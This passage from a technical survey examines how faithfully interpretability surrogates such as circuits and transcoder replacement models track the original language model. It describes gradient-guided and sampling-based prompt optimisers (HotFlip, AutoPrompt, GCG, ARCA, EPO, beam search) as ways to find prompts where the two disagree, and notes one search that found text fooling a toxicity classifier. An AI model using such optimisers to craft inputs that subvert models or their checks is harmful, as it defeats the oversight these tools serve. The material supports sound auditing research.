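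The worst IOI prompt in the mixed test was the sentence about Tiffany and the basketball. The original model strongly favours "Tiffany", while the circuit's top three tokens are "them", "the" and "Daniel", a name from the corrupted prompt. The divergence is 14.64, so if the original model is almost certain of "Tiffany", the circuit gives that name a probability of roughly one in two million. In all ten bad matched cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso print, the circuit wrongly names the giver as the recipient. All of these sentences read naturally and were found without an optimiser.

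Four of the ten worst mixed pairs contain the same sentence, in which Justin gives Erica a kiss, and two more involve a necklace. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the pairs by object, kisses and necklaces had especially high divergences, though divergences were also high for some other objects and places. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts and become active in romantic ones. They did not test this, but it would explain how a circuit could do well on average while lacking components that matter for a minority of prompts.

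The docstring results are harder to interpret because the divergence depends on the corrupted prompt as well as the real one. Seven of the ten worst mixed pairs shared one corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit often predicted "file" even when the real prompt did not contain it. This shows that components outside the circuit can affect the answer, but a high divergence does not reliably show that the real prompt is difficult. A replacement model uses no corrupted prompt, so a scan with one would not have this problem.

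The greater-than circuit held up best. Its worst mixed pairs combine a late year such as 1694, after which only five endings are valid, with a corrupted prompt ending in 01, after which nearly all are. This mismatch explains which pairs are worst, but not the full divergence of 5.31 on the 1694 pair, since outputs uniform over the valid endings would give only ln(98/5), or about 3.0. On this task, top-1 agreement and KL divergence also rank prompts differently. The circuit and the original model both favour 95 on the 1694 prompt, despite the high divergence. On a matched pair with the year 1520, the original model favours 30 and the circuit 21, but the divergence is only 0.60.

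Circuits are built differently from transcoders, and these tests used small models and a few fixed templates, so the numbers don't carry over to replacement models. The tests still show that a surrogate can fail badly on harmless prompts from the task it is supposed to explain.

### Fidelity figures for replacement models

Fidelity varies widely among transcoder-based replacement models. Ameisen and colleagues reported 50% top-1 agreement between their best replacement model and the original, while Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported 98.7% for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model. Their paper, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, studies software that stores facts about a user between conversations. It traces how Qwen-3 models extract a fact, decide whether to update the store, and answer from it.

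| | 18-layer transformer | Qwen-3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders | cross-layer, 10 million features in total | one per layer, 163,840 features each |
| Prompts | varied text resembling pretraining data | 50 for each of three memory tasks |
| Tokens compared | those that M predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence | the first token after a fixed opening of the answer |
| Top-1 agreement | 50% | 98.7% |

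The choice of tokens could account for much of the difference. Ameisen and colleagues excluded every token that was easy for the original model to predict, because they considered such tokens boring. Suppose that a replacement model agrees with M on 99% of easy tokens and 50% of the others, and that 60% of tokens are easy. Excluding the easy tokens would lower its measured agreement from 79% to 50%. Mao and colleagues, by contrast, ended each prompt with the beginning of a structured answer. In the store-updating task, the next word has to be ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. Choosing among four words listed in the instructions leaves much less room for error than continuing an arbitrary web page.

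The sample was also small. The three tasks had 50 prompts each, so a score of 98.7% means two mismatches in 150 prompts. Even for prompts of exactly this kind, the data are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5%. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models scored 97.3%, or four mismatches each.

Mao and colleagues also report an average KL divergence of 0.0004 for the smallest model, computed over the 100 highest-scoring tokens. This average gives a total of 0.06 over the 150 prompts, so no single prompt can have exceeded 0.06 if none of the values are negative. The scan therefore found no serious disagreement on these prompts.

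The description of the test, however, does not specify whether the replacement model included error terms. If it did, it was a local replacement model, which matches the original almost perfectly by construction. In that case, rounding alone might produce a few mismatches and a tiny average divergence, because the experiments used a low-precision number format. Until that is settled, the 98.7% figure is weak evidence about the transcoders.

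Fidelity figures are more informative when different surrogates are tested on the same prompts. On their own prompt set, Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders matched the original model more often than per-layer ones did, and that agreement rose with the number of features. Comparing the two replacement models in the table would require running both kinds of transcoder on the same original model and text.

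### Text unlike the surrogate's training data

An experimenter who suspects that a surrogate works only on the kinds of text used to build it can scan other kinds.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, before transcoders were in common use. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of brackets of 20 types, nested at most ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. They then simplified the second layer's attention, which compares vectors called queries and keys, by reducing these vectors to the few directions that captured most of their variation on 1,000 training sequences.

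With only four directions, the simplified proxy made nearly the same predictions as the original model on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the proxy's predictions differed considerably from it. Studying only the proxy would have led someone to underestimate what the model could do.

Another simplification, which gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position, was faithful on every test set except the one with deeper nesting than in training. On that set it failed in the opposite direction, by being slightly more accurate than the original model. This error matters to a safety auditor too, because the proxy would make the model look more reliable than it is.

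Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a four-layer model trained on Java code. Simplified versions of the model agreed with it less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but agreement didn't drop noticeably on more deeply nested Java. The gap between Java and the other languages was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on unfamiliar languages. That head appears to copy earlier text, which requires precise attention. The code was ordinary and written by people, but the models were small and the simplified versions changed only one component at a time.

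Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, tested transcoders directly. They also proposed a geometric reason for failures on unfamiliar text. The outputs of a layer vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and those directions depend on the kind of text. A transcoder's decoder learns the directions of its training data. Let Π_dec be the projection onto the decoder's r main directions, and Π_new the projection onto the r main directions of the layer's outputs on new text. Lim and colleagues define the faithfulness gap as

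$$\Delta=\lVert \Pi_{new}-\Pi_{dec}\rVert_F$$

where the subscript F means that the entries are squared, added up and square-rooted. Let L(Π) be the average squared length of the part of the layer's output that a projection Π discards on the new text. They prove that

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\Delta^2\;\le\; L(\Pi_{dec})-L(\Pi_{new})\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_d}{2}\Delta^2$$

Here λ₁ and λ_d measure how strong the outputs are along their strongest and weakest directions, and γ is the drop in strength between the r-th direction and the next. If γ is positive, any misalignment increases what the projection loses, by an amount that grows with the square of γ. The theorem covers only this loss inside the network and does not bound the divergence between next-token distributions.

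To close the gap, they rotate the decoder onto the new directions and then refit it by regression, leaving the encoder unchanged. This takes about 2,000 recorded activations and a few seconds. They tested the method with transcoders for GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B, another small open model. The table shows how much cross-entropy changes when the transcoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

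| Text | GPT-2 small, unadapted | GPT-2 small, adapted | Pythia-1.4B, unadapted | Pythia-1.4B, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text from after the model's training cutoff | 0.0281 | 0.0167 | 0.0278 | 0.0269 |
| Financial filings | 0.0201 | 0.0009 | 0.0300 | 0.0230 |
| Prompts meant to induce hallucination | 0.0473 | 0.0014 | 0.0354 | 0.0276 |

For GPT-2 small, adapting the decoder removed 97% of the change on the hallucination prompts. For Pythia on recent web text, it removed only 3%. These results don't establish that the shift in text caused the error the adaptation removed, because the comparison includes no text resembling the training data. Refitting the decoder might reduce the error there as well. Alignment is also not enough on its own. For GPT-2 small on the hallucination prompts, the rotation without the refit closed the gap completely, but a measure of how much the top features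 influence the output fell from 0.74 to 0.44.

Lim and colleagues call the hallucination prompts an adversarial shift, but nobody had optimised those prompts against the transcoders. They are existing text, like the filings and the web pages. The results are also averages, which could hide large errors on a few prompts.

### Agreement on answers and on evidence

Two models may also agree on a text while depending on different parts of it. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) looked for this in eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families to find out whether researchers could use an open model to explain a closed one. None of these models was built to imitate another.

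Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage. For each model they computed the log-odds of the two answers to a prompt x, ℓ(x) = ln P(yes | x) − ln P(no | x). Then they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and defined that sentence's attribution as ℓ(x) − ℓ(x′), where x′ is the prompt without it. They compared two models using r², the share of the variation in one model's values explained by a straight-line fit to the other's. The median r² across pairs of models was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the attributions. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, the median for attributions fell to 0.168.

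These models seem to agree on the answers more than on the reasons, but part of the difference comes from pooling all the questions. Most models give high log-odds when the correct answer is yes and low log-odds when it is no, and this alone produces a high correlation. The two medians were 0.498 and 0.428 among questions whose correct answer is yes, and 0.407 and 0.429 among those whose correct answer is no. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only questions that both models answered correctly, attributions agreed much better than log-odds did, though they caution that this selects a special subset.

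For a disagreement search, what matters is how attributions relate to outputs. For an original model M and a surrogate S,

$$\Delta\ell_M-\Delta\ell_S=\bigl[\ell_M(x)-\ell_S(x)\bigr]-\bigl[\ell_M(x')-\ell_S(x')\bigr]$$

where Δℓ is the attribution. If the models had the same log-odds on both versions of the prompt, their attributions would be the same. So a difference in attribution always comes with a difference in output on x, on x′ or on both. Adding edited copies of each text to a scan would therefore expose some disagreements that the originals conceal. A passage that has lost a sentence usually still reads naturally, whereas one that has lost a word often doesn't.

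Chlenski and colleagues also examined on which prompts a surrogate is reliable. They used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage had the most influence on GPT-4o. Qwen identified that sentence 82% of the time on the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, and 47% of the time on the rest. Sorting the prompts by Qwen's confidence in its answer gave no improvement, so an experimenter who can scan only part of a collection should not assume that the surrogate's least confident prompts are the ones to check.

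### How far a sample reaches

A failure found by scanning is strong evidence because the prompt comes from text that already exists. The share of scanned prompts that fail also estimates how often the surrogate will fail on similar text. A scan that finds no failures is harder to interpret because it can miss rare ones. If a kind of failure affects a fraction f of prompts, a scan of N independent prompts misses it with probability (1 − f)^N. A 95% chance of finding at least one case requires about 3/f prompts. That is 3,000 prompts for a failure as common as the bridge sentence in the first section, and three million for one that affects a prompt in a million. Prompts from the same article resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts.

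uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive how many samples are needed to bound a high percentile of the divergence. The idea is to leave a safety margin, for example by using the sample's 99.5th percentile as an upper bound for the true 99th. With 1,049 independent prompts, this bound holds with 95% probability, whatever the distribution of divergences. For the 99.9th percentile, with a margin of 0.05 percentage points and 99.9% confidence, 31,236 prompts are enough. These are modest numbers, but the bound says nothing about the remaining 0.1% of prompts. The million pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested are also worth much less than a million samples, since each prompt appears in 1,000 of them. They suggest treating the pairs as 1,000 independent samples, which they describe as an underestimate. Statistical methods can extrapolate to failures too rare to appear in a sample, but only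 with assumptions about the tail of the distribution.

Even a scan of the whole collection misses disagreements on text that the collection doesn't contain. The IOI prompts used only eight objects, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso wonder what the circuit would do if Mary were giving someone an atomic bomb. A general collection of web text is far more varied, but it still contains only a tiny fraction of the sentences people could write.

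A scan also doesn't use its results to choose the next prompt. After the sentence about Justin and Erica's kiss, it tests whatever comes next in the collection. An optimiser, such as the one Thompson and colleagues compared with a corpus scan, could instead change the names or replace the kiss with a love letter, keep whichever version raised the divergence, and continue from there.

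## Gradient-guided token search with a fluency penalty

There are about 600,000 ways to change one token in a 12-token prompt when the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and testing them all would take a run of the model for each. Gradient-guided methods use the model's derivatives to estimate which changes are promising, then run the model only on those.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Tokens are discrete, but the vectors that represent them in the model, their embeddings, are lists of real numbers. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, can therefore compute how a small change in the embedding at position i would change any score based on the model's output. Call this gradient g_i. Swapping token a for token b moves the embedding from e_a to e_b, so the estimated change in the score is

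$$(e_b-e_a)\cdot g_i$$

One forward pass (running the model on the prompt) and one backward pass (computing the gradients) give g_i for every position. Computing the estimates for all 600,000 swaps then takes only a matrix multiplication.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to alter characters in news articles so that a neural network would misclassify their topic. The search kept the ten best partly edited versions at each step and could change up to 10% of the characters. It fooled the network on more than 90% of articles, even when the network had to be 90% confident in the wrong topic. The paper also tested swapping whole words in film reviews. To preserve meaning and grammar, the new word had to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and common function words could not be replaced. Under these rules, the search found only 41 successful edits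 of one or two words, for 2% of the reviews that the classifier had got right. The rules left very few swaps to choose from, but they may not explain the whole drop in success, because the two experiments also used different classifiers and texts.

The estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly between the two embeddings. It is often wrong because different words can have embeddings that are far apart. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the estimate only to shortlist tokens. For one position at a time, it takes the k tokens with the highest estimates, runs the model on each of the k resulting prompts and keeps the best.

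They looked for words to insert after a film review so that a model would fill in a blank with a word that matched the review's sentiment. The best insertion for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With it, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a sensible handwritten prompt. The objective didn't reward readable text, and the search didn't produce any.

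Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), published in 2023, is a small variation on this. It makes a shortlist for every position, draws random swaps from all the shortlists, runs the model on each resulting prompt and keeps the best one, whichever position was changed. GCG became the usual starting point for later token optimisers, including the two discussed below that add a fluency penalty.

### ARCA and the log-probability term

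Some searches need to find an output as well as a prompt. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, looked for pairs of a prompt x and an output o with a surprising property, such as a French prompt that the model continues in English. The model also has to produce o when given x, and this yes-or-no condition has no useful gradient. Their algorithm, ARCA, replaces it with a log-probability:

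$$\max_{x,o}\;\phi(x,o)+\mu\ln P(o\mid x)$$

Here φ scores the property and μ is a weight. Consider a candidate token v for position i of the output. The part of the log-probability that depends on v splits in two:

$$\ln P(v\mid x,o_{<i})+\ln P(o_{>i}\mid x,o_{<i},v)$$

The first term is the probability of v given everything before it. A single forward pass gives its exact value for every v, because it is the next-token distribution. The second term is the effect of v on the tokens after it, which has to be estimated. The gradient with respect to v's embedding contains only the second term and is zero at the last position of the output. AutoPrompt relies on that gradient alone, and it never succeeded in the language-switching task, while ARCA sometimes did.

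ARCA also improves the estimate itself by averaging gradients computed at several random tokens, whereas AutoPrompt uses only the gradient at the current token. Jones and colleagues isolated this change by fixing the output in advance, so that the exact term no longer affected the ranking. They searched for prompts that GPT-2 large completes with the name of a given US senator. ARCA succeeded in 72% of attempts and AutoPrompt in 58%. Many of the prompts were lists of capitalised words, so the team repeated the search with lowercase tokens only. This fairly mild restriction lowered ARCA's success rate to 55% and nearly halved AutoPrompt's, to 30%.

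To get more natural prompts, Jones and colleagues added the prompt's average log-probability per token, −H(x), to the objective, with weights between 0 and 1. They also fixed the opening words, such as "She said". The split above applies to this term too. The next-token distribution gives a token's own surprise directly, so only the token's effect on later tokens has to be estimated.

In a task that involved offensive language, they scored each token separately instead of using a neural classifier on the whole text, because the optimiser found text that the classifier misclassified. The same problem could arise with other search objectives.

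ARCA's objective could also be used to compare a model with its surrogate, though Jones and colleagues did not use it this way. With φ = −ln P_S(o | x), μ = 1 and M as the audited model, ARCA would search for whole outputs that M is likely to produce and S is not. The divergence D(x) compares the two models only on the next token.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

With a single penalty weight, a search returns a single compromise between its target and fluency. Thompson and colleagues, whose penalised objective appeared earlier, extended GCG so that one run covers a range of compromises. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximises f(x) − λH(x), where f is any differentiable score, for several values of λ at once. With the settings they used, it works as follows:

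1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens. Choose eight values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards on each prompt to get the gradient of its penalised score at every position.
3. At each position, shortlist the 512 tokens that the gradient favours most.
4. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy replace the token at one random position with a random token from that position's shortlist.
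5. Run the model on all 256 copies and record f and H. For each λ, select the copy with the highest f − λH. These eight selections are the new population, and one copy may fill several places.
6. Every 30 iterations, draw a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keep only the best prompt for that λ and discard the others.

EPO tests 8 × 32 × 300 = 76,800 candidates in 300 iterations. This took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor with Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. GCG is EPO with one prompt and λ = 0.

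Step 6 restarts the search because the population tends to get stuck. Discarding seven of the eight prompts makes the results worse at first, but within ten iterations they are typically better than before at every level of fluency. In the experience of Thompson and colleagues, shorter shortlists make the search converge faster but on much less fluent text.

In one experiment, f was Pythia's score for the next token "dog" minus its score for the most likely alternative. A positive value means that the model predicts "dog". The search rejected prompts that contained the word itself, since it would otherwise often just have repeated it. These are five of the seven prompts on the resulting frontier:

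| Prompt | Score difference | Perplexity | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | −1.58 | 72 | 4.28 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 0.97 | 91 | 4.51 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 208 | 5.34 |
| canine not running and shown by 1. >The | 3.59 | 341 | 5.83 |
| (a jumble of word fragments and symbols) | 4.62 | 18,840 | 9.84 |

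The first gains in score difference require little loss of fluency. Changing "a" to "your" raises the score difference by 2.55 and the cross-entropy by only 0.23. Between the last two rows, cross-entropy rises by 4 for a gain of about 1. If divergence behaved the same way, a fluency limit would only slightly reduce the disagreement a search could find. But the fourth prompt, which meets Thompson and colleagues' limit of 6, is not something anyone would write. The curve's smoothness is also weak evidence that the true frontier is smooth, because EPO selects by penalised scores and so tends to miss prompts where the frontier curves inward.

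A single run of EPO is unreliable. Thompson and colleagues ran it 60 times, from different random prompts, on one neuron that responds to phrases like "for example". The highest activation per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Counting only prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. Someone who ran EPO once and got the 0 would wrongly conclude that no fluent text activates the neuron.

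### EPO compared with a scan

Thompson and colleagues also compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens from the Pile. They drew 50 random directions in the residual stream at each of seven layers and looked for prompts that pushed the model's internal state as far as possible along each one. EPO got further than the scan when its prompts could have any cross-entropy, but the scan did slightly better when EPO's prompts had to have a cross-entropy below 6.

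This second comparison favours the scan a little, because the limit did not apply to the scanned text. An EPO run processes 76,800 prompts of 12 tokens, or about 0.9 million tokens, which is less than 1% of the tokens in the scan. But one scan can serve many targets. If each of the 350 directions took one EPO run, the runs processed about 320 million tokens, more than three times as many as the scan. A disagreement search between two fixed models has only one target, so it would not benefit from sharing a scan.

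With the compute needed for the 100-million-token scan, an experimenter could run EPO more than 100 times and keep the best result. The neuron experiment suggests this would help. At a cross-entropy of about 4, the 60 runs together reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the strongest examples in 500 million tokens of the Pile, although the runs processed only about 55 million tokens. One of the resulting prompts was "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", which reads almost normally. But the experiment covered only one neuron, and a divergence between two models may be harder to optimise than an activation.

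*Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (Saini, Tang and Liu, 2026) uses EPO to find prompts that make models less sycophantic, with a population of 100 and 1,000 iterations. The prompts with the strongest effects were often fragmented, multilingual or incoherent, so the paper explicitly does not treat low cross-entropy as a sign of readability. Starting from a short phrase such as "Please answer honestly" instead of random tokens gave more fluent prompts without much loss of effect. A disagreement search could also start from real sentences.

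### What the penalty does to the search

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) varied the strength of a fluency penalty. They started with an ordinary prompt, such as "How can cities become more eco-friendly?", and had a model write 100 responses to it. They then used GCG to find another prompt that made those responses as likely as possible. They measured success by the KL divergence between the model's responses to the two prompts, where lower is better. A disagreement search would instead compare two models on the same prompt.

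They tested penalty weights of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 1.0 on 100 reference prompts each for Vicuna-7B, a chat model, and Pythia-1B. The Vicuna searches started from prompts suggested by GPT-4, and the Pythia searches from arbitrary tokens. On both models, higher weights gave more probable prompts that matched the reference less well. (The printed formula has the penalty's sign reversed and would reward improbable prompts, but the text and results fit a normal penalty.)

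In the main comparison on Vicuna, the search without a penalty came closer to the reference on 70% of prompts than the search with a penalty weight of 0.05. The penalised prompts were still far from fluent. For the question about cities, the penalised search returned "WHERE6 cantre cityzystitz divent more eco GreeZcaptx". Removing about 15,000 of the tokenizer's 32,000 tokens, so that only common English fragments remained, had no clear effect on the match. It eliminated the special characters but didn't produce sentences.

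The apparent trade-off between fluency and the target that Melamed and colleagues measured is largely due to a weakness of the optimiser. The reference prompt is fluent and has a divergence of exactly zero, so a perfect search that allowed prompts of that length would never have to accept a worse match for the sake of fluency. The penalty makes good prompts harder to reach even when they exist. The same could happen in a disagreement search, so if a penalised search finds only small divergences, the surrogate may be faithful on fluent text, or the optimiser may have failed to reach the fluent prompts on which the surrogate is unfaithful.

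### Why single swaps get stuck

Thompson and colleagues point to words that span two tokens as one cause. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Zagreb" into "Zag" and "reb", and "Belgrade" into "Bel" and "grade". A search that changes one token at a time can get from one name to the other only through "Belreb" or "Zaggrade". If the broken word adds 12 to the total surprise of a 12-token prompt, cross-entropy rises by 1. With λ = 1, the intermediate prompt then scores better than the original only if its divergence is more than 1 higher. The search will usually reject it, even if "Belgrade" would have given a higher divergence without making the prompt less fluent.

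Grammar also traps the search in a similar way. Turning "the dog runs" into "the dogs run" takes two changes, and making only one of them leaves the sentence ungrammatical. EPO also keeps the length of each prompt fixed, so it cannot add an adjective or replace a one-token name with a two-token one.

Trying pairs of swaps would help, but there are too many. With 12 positions and a shortlist of 512 tokens for each, a prompt has 6,144 single swaps and about 17 million pairs. EPO samples only 32 of the single swaps per prompt in each iteration.

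The range of λ values partly solves this problem. At λ = 0.1, "Belreb" raises the penalty by only 0.1, so a small rise in divergence is enough for it to survive. One of its copies may then complete "Belgrade". Because step 5 pools the copies of all eight prompts, the repaired prompt can immediately fill the places with higher λ as well. Thompson and colleagues say that both this range and the restarts help the search escape such traps, but the spread over 60 runs shows that many still get stuck. They suggest allowing insertions and deletions, and Melamed and colleagues suggest the same for their own search.

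### The same step for two models

No published experiment tests EPO on the divergence between a language model and its replacement model, so the adaptation described here is an inference from the algorithm and from how transcoders work.

The target f becomes D(x). Let s_M(v) and s_S(v) be the scores that M and S give token v before converting them into probabilities. The derivatives of D are

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial s_S(v)}=P_S(v)-P_M(v),\qquad \frac{\partial D}{\partial s_M(v)}=P_M(v)\left[\ln\frac{P_M(v)}{P_S(v)}-D\right]$$

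Backpropagation carries the first set of derivatives through S and the second through M, down to the embeddings. This gives two gradients for each position, g_i^S and g_i^M. A replacement model uses M's embeddings, so the estimated effect of a swap is

$$\Delta D\approx(e_b-e_a)\cdot\left(g_i^M+g_i^S\right)$$

A distilled model has its own embeddings, so the search computes a separate product for each model and adds the two. The sum only makes sense if token b is the same text for both models, so they must share a tokenizer.

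Every candidate now needs a forward pass through both models. With EPO's settings, that makes 153,600 forward passes instead of 76,800, plus 2,400 backward passes through each model. The total compute doubles if S takes as much compute to run as M, and wide transcoders can make S take more. Because the search edits tokens directly, it also needs the round-trip check for noncanonical sequences.

The estimate has two weaknesses that a neuron's activation would not have. The first arises when the models agree. Divergence is then at its minimum, zero, and both sets of derivatives are zero as well, so the gradient gives no direction at all. Near agreement it can mislead. Suppose M gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, while S scores the first 0.1 higher than the second. The divergence is 0.001. Now take two swaps that leave M unchanged:

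| Score gap in S after the swap | Estimated change in D | Actual change in D |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.05 | +0.43 |
| −2 | −0.05 | +0.43 |

Both swaps create equally large disagreements in opposite directions. The gradient underestimates the first and ranks the second among the worst candidates, so the search would not shortlist the second. A search that starts from ordinary text on which S does well will have this problem at nearly every prompt. Taking candidates from both ends of the ranking would help, as would starting from the most divergent prompts found by a scan.

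Starting from a scan would also help in choosing λ. If divergences near 0.01 are typical, then even at λ = 0.1, a drop of 0.1 in cross-entropy changes the objective by as much as the whole divergence, so EPO would begin by making the text more fluent instead of increasing the disagreement. Thompson and colleagues warn that their settings suit a target on the same scale as cross-entropy.

The second weakness comes from the transcoders. A feature whose input is below zero is switched off by its ReLU, and no gradient passes through it. If a swap would raise a feature's input from −0.1 to 0.5, the feature would activate and might change S's prediction, but its contribution to the gradient is zero. Nearly all of a transcoder's features are off on any given token, so the gradient through S reflects only the few that are already active.

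This makes the search better at finding features the transcoder misses than features it wrongly activates. If a new token should activate a feature and the transcoder fails to respond, M's prediction changes and S's does not, and the gradient through M can reflect that change. If the token wrongly activates a feature that was off, only S's prediction changes, so the gradient through M does not reflect the error.

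One remedy is to treat switched-off features during the backward pass as if they had a small slope. This affects only which candidates are shortlisted, because the search still computes each candidate's true divergence. Saini and colleagues avoided the problem for sparse autoencoders, which decompose a model's internal state into features much like a transcoder's. Their objective uses the features' encoder directions instead of their activations, so it has a gradient whether or not the features are on. A disagreement search can't do the same, because the divergence depends on the transcoders' outputs.

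### How much the gradient matters

Whether these weaknesses would ruin a search depends on how much it relies on the gradient. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 token optimisers on four open models of 8 to 26 billion parameters. Each optimiser was run to make a fixed target response as likely as possible, with the same compute limit of roughly one standard GCG run. Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the optimisers by the lowest loss reached in each run and averaged the ranks, so the best possible score was 1 and the worst was 14.

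| Optimiser | Difference from GCG | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | samples candidates slightly differently | about 3 |
| MAC | carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps | about 3.5 |
| GCG | – | about 4.5 |
| RAL | PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient | about 5 |

HotFlip, which relies least on exact testing, came last by a wide margin. PEZ and GBDA, which optimise continuous stand-ins for tokens, also did poorly.

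Surprisingly, RAL did about as well as GCG even though its shortlists are random. Their mean ranks differ by less than 1.48, which is not statistically significant. PAL differs from RAL only in using the gradient to choose its shortlists, so comparing the two is the fairest test of the gradient. PAL's mean rank was better by about two, which shows that the gradient does help. But much of the search's success evidently comes from testing each candidate exactly. If gradients through the transcoders turn out to be useless, an experimenter could still search by random swaps, which would be somewhat less effective but would need no backward passes.

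This ranking does not include EPO, and none of the objectives in it contained a fluency penalty. Adding one could change the ranking considerably. Ben-Tov and Sharif's random swaps only had to lower the loss, but with a penalty they would also have to fit the surrounding text. A token drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 has an average surprise of at least ln 50,000, or 10.8. If it replaces a token with a surprise of 4 in a 12-token prompt, cross-entropy rises by nearly 0.6, before counting the damage to the tokens that follow. At λ = 1, most such candidates would be wasted. A search that drew replacements from a language model's predictions would waste far fewer.

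## Letting a language model propose the candidates

A search that swaps in arbitrary tokens produces mostly broken text and needs a fluency penalty to reject it. If a language model writes the candidates instead, most of them read naturally from the start. The search's success then depends on the proposal distribution, from which it draws candidates, because it cannot find a prompt that this distribution does not produce.

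The experiments in this section were searches for text in a given style or text that activates a chosen feature. None of them measured the divergence between two models, so any lesson for a disagreement search is an inference.

### Independent draws and beam search

The simplest method samples whole prompts from a language model p and computes D(x) for each. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a hit, meaning its divergence is large enough to matter. The chance of at least one hit in 10,000 draws is then 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. The same calculation applies to scanning existing text, but sampling never runs out of text, and an experimenter can steer it by fixing the opening words.

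Sampling also limits how unnatural the result can be. Each draw produces a given string x with probability p(x), so the best of N draws is x with probability at most N·p(x). If one draw in a million from p is garbled, the best of 1,000 draws is garbled at most one time in 1,000. The same bound applies to good text that is rare under p, such as a sensible sentence about an unlikely event, so independent draws will almost never produce it.

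Beam search uses the divergence to guide the writing. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) compared several prompt optimisers, including a beam search method called BEAST. BEAST keeps a set of unfinished prompts, the beam. At each step it samples several likely next tokens for every prompt in the beam, scores all the extended prompts and keeps the best. It needs no gradients, and one forward pass gives both a prompt's score and the predictions for its next token. If M writes the candidates, the forward pass that gives M's distribution for D(x) also gives the probabilities for sampling the next token.

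Selecting at every token weakens the guarantee of fluency. A search that keeps the best of 32 sampled tokens at each of 12 steps can make a particular prompt up to 32¹², or about 10¹⁸, times as likely as it is under p. The search can therefore produce text that sampling from p would almost never produce, including garbled text.

Beam search is also likely to miss prompts whose disagreement appears only at the end. In the first section's sentence about the tunnel and the bridge, M and S might agree perfectly up to "The tunnel is closed but", so the search would drop this opening in favour of others that already show some divergence. Cardoso and colleagues point out a related problem for a hypothetical feature that responds only to the token "foo". A search that can only add tokens at the end will produce "foo foo foo", even if different text before "foo" would activate the feature more. Their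 method therefore also inserts tokens in the middle.

### The acceptance rule

The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm edits one prompt repeatedly and decides at random whether to keep each edit. In the long run, its prompts follow a distribution of the experimenter's choice. Here that is the distribution from the sampling form of the search problem:

$$q^*(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{D(x)/\lambda}$$

Let r(x′ | x) be the probability of proposing x′ when the current prompt is x, and let a(x→x′) be the probability of accepting it. The algorithm chooses a so that moves from x to x′ are as frequent as moves back:

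$$q^*(x)\,r(x'\mid x)\,a(x\to x')=q^*(x')\,r(x\mid x')\,a(x'\to x)$$

If the prompts already follow q*, these balanced moves leave the distribution unchanged. The equation holds if the search always accepts the move in one direction and accepts the opposite move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two flows:

$$a(x\to x')=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{q^*(x')\,r(x\mid x')}{q^*(x)\,r(x'\mid x)}\right\}=\min\left\{1,\;e^{(D(x')-D(x))/\lambda}\;\frac{p(x')\,r(x\mid x')}{p(x)\,r(x'\mid x)}\right\}$$

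The normalising constant of q*, a sum over all prompts, cancels. Now suppose the search picks a random position i and draws a new token from p's exact conditional distribution, given all the tokens before and after it. The two prompts differ only at i, so

$$\frac{r(x\mid x')}{r(x'\mid x)}=\frac{p(x_i\mid x_{-i})}{p(x'_i\mid x_{-i})}=\frac{p(x)}{p(x')}$$

where x₋ᵢ stands for the other tokens. The last fraction in the rule then equals 1, which leaves

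$$a(x\to x')=\min\left(1,\;e^{(D(x')-D(x))/\lambda}\right)$$

The search accepts every edit that raises the divergence. It also accepts some edits that lower it, which lets the search leave a local maximum. For example, if an edit lowers the divergence from 2.0 to 1.4 and λ is 0.5, the acceptance probability is e^(−1.2), or about 30%. The rule has no term for fluency because fluency comes entirely from the proposals.

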